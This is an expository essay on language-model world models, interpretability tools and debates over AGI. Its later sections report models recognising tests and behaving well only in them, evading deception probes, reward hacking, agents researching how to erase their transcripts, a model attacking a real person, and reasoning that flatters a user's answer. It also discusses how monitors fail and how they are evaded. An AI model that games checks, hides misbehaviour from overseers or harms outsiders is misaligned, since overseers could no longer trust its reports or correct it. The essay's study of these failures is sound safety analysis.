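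Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So they altered the internal activity until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc to a black one, and let the network continue. If the network used the board, its moves should now fit the altered position. Its predictions differed from the legal moves for that position by an average of 2.68 moves without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The alteration worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach.

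A simpler, linear probe had failed in this experiment, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it failed because the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for those labels works. This encoding stores the board efficiently because the same rule covers both players.

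Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. On the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. With an accurate board, the second move should be about as easy as the first, which would keep the rate below 0.2%. Yuan and Søgaard could also match one model's internal representations to another's with up to 99% accuracy, without telling the matching program which ones corresponded. This mainly shows that the models learned similar structures, which need not be boards, though Yuan and Søgaard take it as strong evidence of a shared board.

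These experiments show that a network can learn a good deal about a hidden world from form alone, at least when strict rules govern that world. They don't show that it learns what the symbols refer to. Nothing in the network specifies that the game is about squares and discs, and the same network would work equally well for any other game with the same structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that structural matches of this kind are too easy to find to establish meaning without some further link.

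### Good predictions from a bad map

A low rate of illegal moves can also be misleading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks a column at random knows nothing about the board. But the share of positions in which no column is full, so that every choice is legal, is

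(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

By the usual measure, the program would seem to have an almost perfect model of the game.

To expose such cases, Vafa and colleagues compare longer continuations in two ways. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same situation. The same continuations can follow both, so a model fails if it allows a continuation after only one of them. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different situations. It measures how many of the continuations that are possible after only one of them the model identifies, and how many of those it identifies are correct.

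Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey was a list of turns through a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and probes could read the taxi's location from their internal activity. But they did badly on the new tests. The street maps reconstructed from their output included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that passed over other streets. The networks' ability to find routes broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

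A weakness of these measures is that researchers have to choose a threshold above which a continuation counts as possible, because a language model gives every token some probability. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) develops a test that avoids sensitive thresholds by searching for sequences that cause the model to make errors. It also notes that probes can suggest a sound world model where there is none, and cites a 2024 analysis that found the Othello network's model of the board to be fragmented. Still, the failure on detours doesn't depend on any threshold, and is what one would expect from an incoherent map.

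Vafa also led a study of planetary motion, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). The researchers trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had absorbed Newton's mechanics should extrapolate according to the law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

in which the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Instead, the formula that best fitted the network's predictions of force made no physical sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), even 20 billion tokens of training data did not make gravitational forces appear in the network's internal representations. That paper investigates whether the cause lies in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of solution that its design and training favour.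 The missing law has practical costs, because networks that did better on this test of extrapolation also did better when researchers trained them further on related tasks.

Failure on detours resembles large models' trouble with altered riddles. But the taxi and planet networks were trained only on journeys and orbits, while a commercial model was trained on text about maps and gravity and can write out Newton's law. Such a model can also build a world model in its chain of thought, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Vafa's results show that accurate prediction isn't proof of a sound world model, but they don't rule out that a language model could have one.

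### Learning from video and action

LeCun, who argues that compounding errors doom language models, wants to replace them with systems that learn by predicting video and the effects of actions. His design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each video frame x into a shorter list of numbers that describes the scene. A predictor P takes that description and an action a, such as moving a robot's hand to the left, and estimates the description of the next frame. Training reduces the gap between the estimate and the actual description,

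‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖².

The system doesn't have to predict every pixel. In a video of a windy street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a program that tried to would use most of its capacity on leaves. The encoder can leave them out and keep the position of the cars. But if E left out everything and gave the same numbers for every frame, the gap would be zero even though the system had learned nothing, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

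To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries out many possible sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms to pick up simple objects and put them down elsewhere, in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. However, it was sensitive to the camera's position, had trouble planning far ahead and needed a picture of the goal.

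*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that researchers judge V-JEPA 2, its successor V-JEPA 2.1 and another recent system, LeWorldModel, mainly by planning, probes and usefulness for other tasks. These measures suit the purpose. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) describes a benchmark in which how faithfully a system followed actions predicted success far better than the accuracy of individual pixels did. But such scores can't show whether LeCun's approach would fix the failures of language models, because moving a cup has so little in common with citing a court case.

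The planet experiment should worry supporters of this approach. The network's data were the positions of planets, which are closer to what a camera records than to prose, but observation and prediction were evidently not enough for it to find the law behind them. Supporters could answer that the network never acted, and that a system that can push things learns to separate causes from coincidences. That is plausible for objects like cups, but Newton found the law without being able to push the planets. Supporters could also answer that a network with the right design would find the law.

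Language models can also be part of systems that perceive and act. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and the π models from the company Physical Intelligence, which are trained on language together with images, the robot's sense of its own position and records of its movements. In these systems, training can favour internal states because they help the robot act successfully. This meets the two conditions for reference more directly than training on text does.

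### What perception would change

Perception would do little to stop a model from inventing a birthday. Adam Kalai's date of birth, for example, is an arbitrary fact that appears in a few records and that a camera could not otherwise reveal. Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on errors that applies to any such fact missing from the training data, whether those data are text or video. Court cases also exist as documents, so a lawyer who has never heard of a case knows no more about it than a model does, despite a lifetime of seeing and touching things. The lawyer avoids inventing details by looking the case up or admitting ignorance.

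Training on images doesn't seem to determine how much a model guesses either. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra both accept pictures, yet GPT-6.2 Astra guesses far more often on AA-Omniscience. Comparing commercial models can't show whether images and video reduce hallucination, because the models also differ in size, training text and post-training. A controlled comparison would train two models on the same text, add pictures for only one, and give both the same written questions. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which models trained on pictures and text matched people's judgements about words better than models trained on text alone, but a model with more human-like concepts may still guess. Models that accept pictures can also hallucinate in a new way, by describing objects that aren't there.

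Grounding should help more with errors about physical situations. A system that simulated the trip to the car wash would find that walking there leaves the car at home. Researchers could test this prediction of LeCun's theory. But language models avoid such mistakes most of the time, and Claude made them more than four times as often as Gemini. Both accept images, so something other than exposure to images must account for the difference.

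Counting objects in a picture is the clearest case where better perception would help, because misread pictures cause most of the errors that leading models still make on easy questions. Those models had already trained on images, so more training on images may not be enough. Action might also help. People count a crowded set of mugs by pointing at each one or moving their heads to see behind it, and a model that could zoom in and mark what it had counted would have a similar advantage. LeCun's design isn't obviously better suited to counting, because an encoder that learns to drop unpredictable detail might keep "several mugs on a table" and lose the exact number, which a robot rarely needs.

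The theory helps least with value misalignment. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person it had described as simulated. This looks like a failure of grounding, but evidence that the person was real did not stop the attack. In LeCun's proposal, a system predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses those that minimise a cost function its designers define. He argues that built-in costs could act as guardrails. But a cost function that failed to capture what the designers wanted would encourage reward hacking, as a flawed reward does in a language model.

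## What reading a model's internal activity can fix

A flawed reward can go unnoticed for a long time if the model behaves well in tests. Some researchers therefore want to inspect the network as well as its output. Developers can record every number a language model computes, but the numbers are unlabeled. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and how the network uses them. They hope that developers who can see why a model failed will be able to fix the cause.

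### From numbers to concepts

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the vector, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from across the network.

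The simplest way to read a vector h is with a linear probe. Researchers collect vectors from texts they have already labelled, such as true and false statements, and look for weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b positive for one label and negative for the other. They then test the probe on new texts, preferably about other subjects, because a probe trained on short true statements and long false ones may detect only length. Even if a probe passes this test, the network may not use the information the probe detects, which is why Li and colleagues also altered their Othello network's internal representation of the board.

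A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody named in advance. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation vector as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and training pushes most of the strengths f to zero. The output is a short list of active features from a dictionary that may contain millions. People can name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write the names and score them. A good name should let a reader predict which new texts will activate the feature. Not everyone thinks the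 extra dictionary is necessary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that ordinary neurons are predictable enough to study directly.

Features alone show only what a network represents, so researchers use circuit tracing to study how it gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features in place of the neurons. They calculated how strongly the active features increased or decreased one another's activity on a given prompt, then pruned the result to a readable diagram. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

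That diagram describes the replacement, so they tested it on the real model. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model took an intermediate step through Texas. But the method has large gaps. It gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do.

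The California swap is a form of steering. Researchers choose a direction v and a strength α, then replace h with h + αv as the model writes, which changes its answer. If α is too large, the text becomes garbled. Steering is convincing when the behaviour changes as predicted, a random direction of the same size has no such effect, and the model still does unrelated tasks well.

The newest tools translate activation vectors into sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about a vector, using example vectors paired with questions and answers. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need those pairs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a vector into text, and the other turns the text back into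 a vector. Training rewards them when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the text can't be graded directly because nobody knows what the original vector encodes. Training doesn't penalize an invented detail if the second copy ignores it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

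Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name the sport that Michael Batkin plays because it didn't recognise the name. It answered "Pickleball" when run as a base model, without the usual conversation format. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to a group of features they labelled "can't answer". This group is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

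They tested this by strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question, which made the model name a random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact isn't. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which held back the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name a paper. Suppressing the known-answer features enough made it decline the Karpathy question too.

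This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models make up details about obscure real papers more often than about invented ones. But the account is incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a comparable mechanism in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. They used three sets of questions, some of which had no answer. For example, the passage that a model had to read might not contain the fact in question. Before a model writes anything, its last layer gives every possible first token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. They measured

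Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention).

A positive Δ means that the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the model then wrote 97.6% of the time. The models were about to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Yet in random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, Δ was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. The networks' activity contained some sign that a question was unanswerable, but the models often answered anyway. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

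To find the parts responsible, they put an adjustable gate on every attention head and every block of neurons, then trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed all the gates to shut, and a separate run pushed them all to open. Parts whose gates stayed open in the first run promote answering, and parts whose gates stayed shut in the second promote abstention. Across models, these made up a median of 5.2% of the parts. Those that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

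Changing the circuit directly did not help much. Amplifying the parts that promote abstention by up to three times cut the rate of false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A developer could make the same trade by moving a confidence threshold. Removing the parts that promote answering made the models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, which suggests that promoting answers is only part of what they do.

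Reading the circuit worked better. A small network given only the contributions of these parts was right 81.4% of the time about whether to answer, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and it wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The same network did no better than Δ when given randomly chosen parts. However, HaMI, an existing general-purpose detector that reads whole activation vectors without using the circuit, averaged 79.2%, so locating the circuit added only about two percentage points. On question sets not used in training, the small network's advantage over Δ shrank from 12.2 points to 6.9.

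In both studies, the decision to answer is partly separate from having an answer, but the mechanisms differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default until something familiar switches the refusal off. In the ten open models, the push to abstain arrives late, after the push to answer has built up. Post-training could explain the difference, since developers can make a model more or less ready to decline, but the studies also used different questions and methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether models recognise unanswerable questions, so their results don't cover wrong answers to answerable ones, such as the wrong date for a birthday on record.

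### Detecting hallucinations with probes and with repeated answers

A detector for long answers has to identify which part is false. In 2025, Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe ranked an invented item above a genuine one about 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy, a method that doesn't use the model's internal activity.

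Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. Software asks the model the same question several times, and a language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the semantic entropy is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If a model gave ten different birthdays for Adam Kalai, the semantic entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" would have an entropy of zero, even if no two used the same words. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning.

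Customers can use semantic entropy on a commercial model whose internals are secret, because the method needs only repeated answers. It requires running the model several times per question, although Jannik Kossen and colleagues later trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single run. It also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model answers "Einstein" ten times when the correct answer is Fermi, the semantic entropy is zero. A probe might do better here if the network holds some trace of the correct answer.

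In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Those tests didn't suit the measure, because a model that replies "I don't know" ten times has the same entropy as one that gives the right answer ten times.

Detecting hallucinations reduces them only if something acts on the detection. In early 2026, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, used probes as a reward in reinforcement learning. The probes flagged doubtful claims in the output of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, and training rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing them. The system became 58% less likely to hallucinate and kept its performance on standard benchmarks. This is the clearest evidence that reading internal activity can reduce hallucination, though it comes from one fairly small model and a company with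 an interest in the result.

A model trained with a probe as its reward may learn to score well on the probe instead of becoming more honest. Researchers saw this when they penalised models for whatever a deception probe flagged during coding tasks. Some models kept cheating and added justifications that kept the probe from flagging it. In others, the internal activity drifted during training until the probe no longer detected the deception. Combining a heavy penalty with a limit on how far training could move the model sometimes produced honest behaviour. A developer who wants better-calibrated answers can avoid the problem by scoring the model's stated confidence against the facts, as Damani, Puri and colleagues did, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

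### Whether written reasoning matches the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that one path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

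That mismatch is harmless, since both methods give 95. In a more troubling example, they asked the model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that the user had already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but the traced circuit showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine that fit.

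In 2025, Anthropic measured how common such omissions are by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Later that year, METR replied that those hints were too easy. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, it almost always wrote the steps down. A chain of thought is therefore most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

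That condition holds for fewer and fewer tasks. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Interpretability tools can recover some of the reasoning steps missing from a model's output. Anthropic describes a "workspace" inside Claude that holds these intermediate ideas. Researchers read it with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how small changes at a middle layer would affect the output. The lens then lists the words that the layer's activity makes the model more likely to produce. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and writes only "Austin", the lens should show "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits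 Updates*, present a version that recovers intermediate steps more reliably, mainly by discarding groups of activations that produce noisy readings.

There is little evidence that findings about a model's internal activity have made its reasoning more reliable. In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues studied two-step questions like the one about Dallas and found that models sometimes worked out the first step in layers too late for the rest of the network to use it. Copying the activity from a later layer back to an earlier one produced the right answer to up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. But the researchers had to try many copies and know the right answer to recognise the one that worked. Having the model write down the first step has much the same effect, because the network then starts again at its first layer with the result in its input.

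In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention heads that attended less to the correct option, and weakening a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The diagnosis is impressive, but the model could already answer the questions. The intervention removed a reluctance to help someone dangerous, which a developer might prefer to keep.

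Longer chains of thought, harnesses that preserve them and external checks explain the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 and on long tasks. These methods all improve reasoning without requiring anyone to know how the network represents a problem.

### Steering misaligned models

Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that increase or reduce misalignment. In 2025, OpenAI researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad examples. One feature that had grown stronger was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. This supports the view that narrow training causes broad misalignment by strengthening a kind of character in the model. The researchers also restored the model's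 behaviour without using this feature, by training it further on about 120 good examples.

Steering a model by altering its internal activity can have side effects. Anthropic found directions in the activity of two small open models that correspond to cruelty, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. Subtracting a direction after training reduced the trait but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. Adding the direction during training worked better. Because the addition already supplied the trait, training shifted the model's own parameters less in that direction. Once Anthropic removed the addition, the finished model had less of the trait and had lost little general ability.

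Steering has also shown that a reassuring test result was wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Transcripts of the original tests could not have revealed this. The 8% is only a rough estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because steering only partly removed the recognition, and pushing a network away from its normal activity might itself cause some misbehaviour.

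Translating a model's internal activity into text can reveal suspicions that the model never writes down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning it. Counts of written remarks about tests, such as those Järviniemi and colleagues made for Mythos 5 and its successors, may therefore underestimate how often models suspect they are being tested.

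Researchers can use probes to look for cheating as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction calculated by averaging a model's activations on simple examples of cheating on code and subtracting the average for honest examples. The direction also activates on ordinary web text about computers designed to do well on speed tests, which suggests that it represents gaming a measure in general. Probes built on this signal caught cheating that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. Goodfire also reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models, but some of the behaviour it describes, such as reasoning about hidden tests, is much milder than stealing an answer key.

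### Whether developers can do without it

The best argument that interpretability is necessary concerns deception. If one model gives a wrong answer by mistake and another gives the same answer to hide what it can do, the answers alone cannot distinguish the models. Behaviour over many trials reveals more, as the one-sided excuses for Mythos 5's attacks did, but this method relies on the model behaving in trials as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises trials can behave well in them and badly in real use, and only evidence from inside the network or from real use would expose it.

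The argument is weaker for hallucination and brittle reasoning. Anyone with the correct answer can identify a false one without knowing what caused it, and developers can train against the error. Web search and proof checkers have brought improvements without any look inside the model. Even for misalignment, the largest measured improvement, in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, came from ordinary training. However, interpretability could help to determine whether their model had improved or had learned to recognise the test dilemmas.

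The attack on Hugging Face supports both reading what models write and reading their internal activity. OpenAI's report states that its monitor of written reasoning "would have caught the initial relevant activity" more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes this and accepts it as a case for reading what models write. But he points out that the agents had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts, and that METR's 91-page report contains no analysis of the network's internal activity. METR's investigators couldn't rerun the main model. A monitor that reads text would probably have been enough in July 2026, but it might not be enough for agents that were better at hiding what they did.

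The leading research teams no longer expect to explain a network completely soon. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical problems on which they could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team, which used to aim to understand networks fully by taking them apart, now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of particular incidents. It continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

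Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Monitors have to be very reliable because the models are used so heavily. According to Goodfire, Anthropic's investigation of its recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A monitor that raised a false alarm on one harmless transcript in a thousand would have wrongly flagged about 481,000.

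An unreliable monitor can still be worth adding to another one. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning and a probe each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the probe adds nothing. The cheating that only Goodfire's probes caught suggests that the misses overlap only partly, at least until training leads models to evade the probes as well.

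## What the failures imply about the distance to general intelligence

Finding out why a network made a mistake doesn't show how far it is from general intelligence. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, which can take specialists weeks. It was right on 96.8% of single attempts at the one-minute questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. It did about as well at research mathematics as at tasks like counting coffee mugs, even though Kelly and colleagues chose to keep easy questions that some models fail.

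### How one system can do both

The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4 when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

People and models have difficulty with different tasks partly because they get different practice. A child spends years looking at objects before learning algebra, while developers train a model on whatever tasks they can supply and score, which favours mathematics.

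A theorem also needs only one successful attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Now suppose a model gets each easy question right 98% of the time. The chance that it gets 200 in a row right is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

A system that is almost certain to prove a theorem given many attempts can also be almost certain to get at least one answer wrong in a day of simple questions. The extra attempts help only if something can identify the successful one, as Lean does by checking proofs.

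Expert guidance can also raise the chance of success. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. He doubts that current AI could have done it alone and argues that a system with general intelligence wouldn't have needed that guidance.

How much a famous theorem or a missed easy question matters depends on the definition of AGI.

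| Definition | Proving a famous theorem | Missing an easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Adds nothing, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics | Costs a few points at most |
| Chollet | Counts for little if the system needed enormous practice | Counts heavily if the task is new to the system |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Is irrelevant, since most people can't do it | Can fail the whole test if the testers find it |
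| OpenAI's Charter | Shows ability in one small profession | Matters where someone has to pay for checking |

### Something essential is missing

Marcus and LeCun both argue that language models can't reach AGI without a change of design. Their reasoning has roughly this form:

1. Language models keep failing in the same ways as they grow.
2. The failures come from how the models work, so more data and larger networks won't remove them.
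3. General intelligence requires the ability that the models lack.
4. So AGI has to wait for a different kind of system.

Marcus thinks the missing part of general intelligence is explicit symbols and rules, while LeCun thinks it is a world model learned from video and action. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that people who claim AGI has arrived mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world.

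*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the evidence for the first two premises. It distinguishes failures "intrinsic to LLM architectures" from weaknesses in particular fields and from answers that change when someone rewords the question. One intrinsic failure is the reversal curse, in which a model learns that A is B but can't work out that B is A. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but was much less likely to name her son when given her name. Another intrinsic failure is interference between old and new information. When a model has to report a patient's latest blood pressure from a long series of updates, the earlier readings disrupt its answer much more than they would a person's.

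The survey is better evidence that these failures exist than that the architecture causes them. Researchers blame the reversal curse on training that predicts text in only one direction, and most of their remedies add reversed text to the training data without changing the network. Song and colleagues give three causes for the biases that models share with people, and only one is architectural. That one is a design that makes the order of the input matter, and the other two are biased training text and the biases of the people who rate answers.

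Much of the evidence also comes from older models, such as GPT-4, o1 and o3-mini. According to the survey, models at the time struggled to count reliably and to perform basic operations on letters. Nine months later, GPT-6.2 Astra almost always got the text versions of such tasks right, though it still made errors on versions with pictures.

In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the survey, considers language models part of the route to AGI but doubts that scaling alone will fix every failure. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further and calls a chain of thought "next-token prediction dressed up". That is a fair description of how a model produces its reasoning, but it doesn't identify any problem that the method can't solve.

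In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus writes that he feels vindicated because the model built symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which he has long said AI must be able to do. He adds that nobody knows how robust this ability is. If it is robust, he was right about what intelligence needs, but a language model acquired this ability sooner than his argument would suggest.

The best reply to Marcus and LeCun is that developers keep adding what the models lack, through reinforcement learning, tools and harnesses that preserve reasoning. If these additions count as a new architecture, the critics were right that something was missing, but developers added it much faster than the critics implied.

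### Reliability keeps improving

Many developers instead think the failures will become less common as training improves, because models already have most of the necessary abilities and will learn to use them more consistently. If so, closing the remaining distance depends more on time and computing power than on new inventions.

Progress has sped up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. But a model's average benchmark score can rise without the model becoming consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency more directly. GPT-6 Astra got 3.2% of single attempts wrong, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released later the same autumn, got 2.2% wrong. If every new version cut errors by the same proportion, it would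 take about eight more versions to reach one error in 1,000. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the last errors may be the hardest to remove.

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that if language models had less economic impact than expected, the reason would be their unreliability. He compared them to self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything long before people could trust them.

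Training also improves only what the scoring covers. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was more capable. Reliability can therefore improve while value misalignment gets worse.

### Distance has no single value

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" for models that solve hard mathematics problems but fail very simple ones. This unevenness suggests that asking how far away AGI is may be the wrong question. A single distance would make sense if people and models found roughly the same tasks easy and hard, because models could then move up the same scale as people. Since they don't, a model can be far ahead of most people in number theory but behind them at reading a diagram, and no single number describes its position.

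A definition of general intelligence can still give a single distance to it by specifying what counts. Under Legg's test, the distance is the time until the last ordinary weakness disappears, however good the model is at mathematics. Although models' abilities are uneven, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Epoch can usefully summarise their results in an index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on that index, though they were 17 points apart when Epoch tested them on its own work. The index is good enough to show the general trend but too crude to show whether a particular model can do a particular job.

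### People make mistakes too

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current models already have general intelligence. They pointed out that nobody expects a generally intelligent person to be perfect. People misremember, reason badly and behave badly, so these failures alone can't rule out general intelligence in a machine. This argument is sound but incomplete, because comparing people with models also depends on how often each fails, and in what way.

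People also invent explanations. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked the volunteers to explain their choice. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified their supposed choice with details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it explained how it had added numbers by describing the method taught in school instead of the one it had used. But the volunteers had been tricked, whereas a model may invent a court case when asked an ordinary question.

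On simple questions, the best models make fewer errors than one person does. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people got 9.2% of the original questions wrong. If three people answered each question independently and the majority decided, the error rate would be

3 × 0.092² × 0.908 + 0.092³ ≈ 2.4%.

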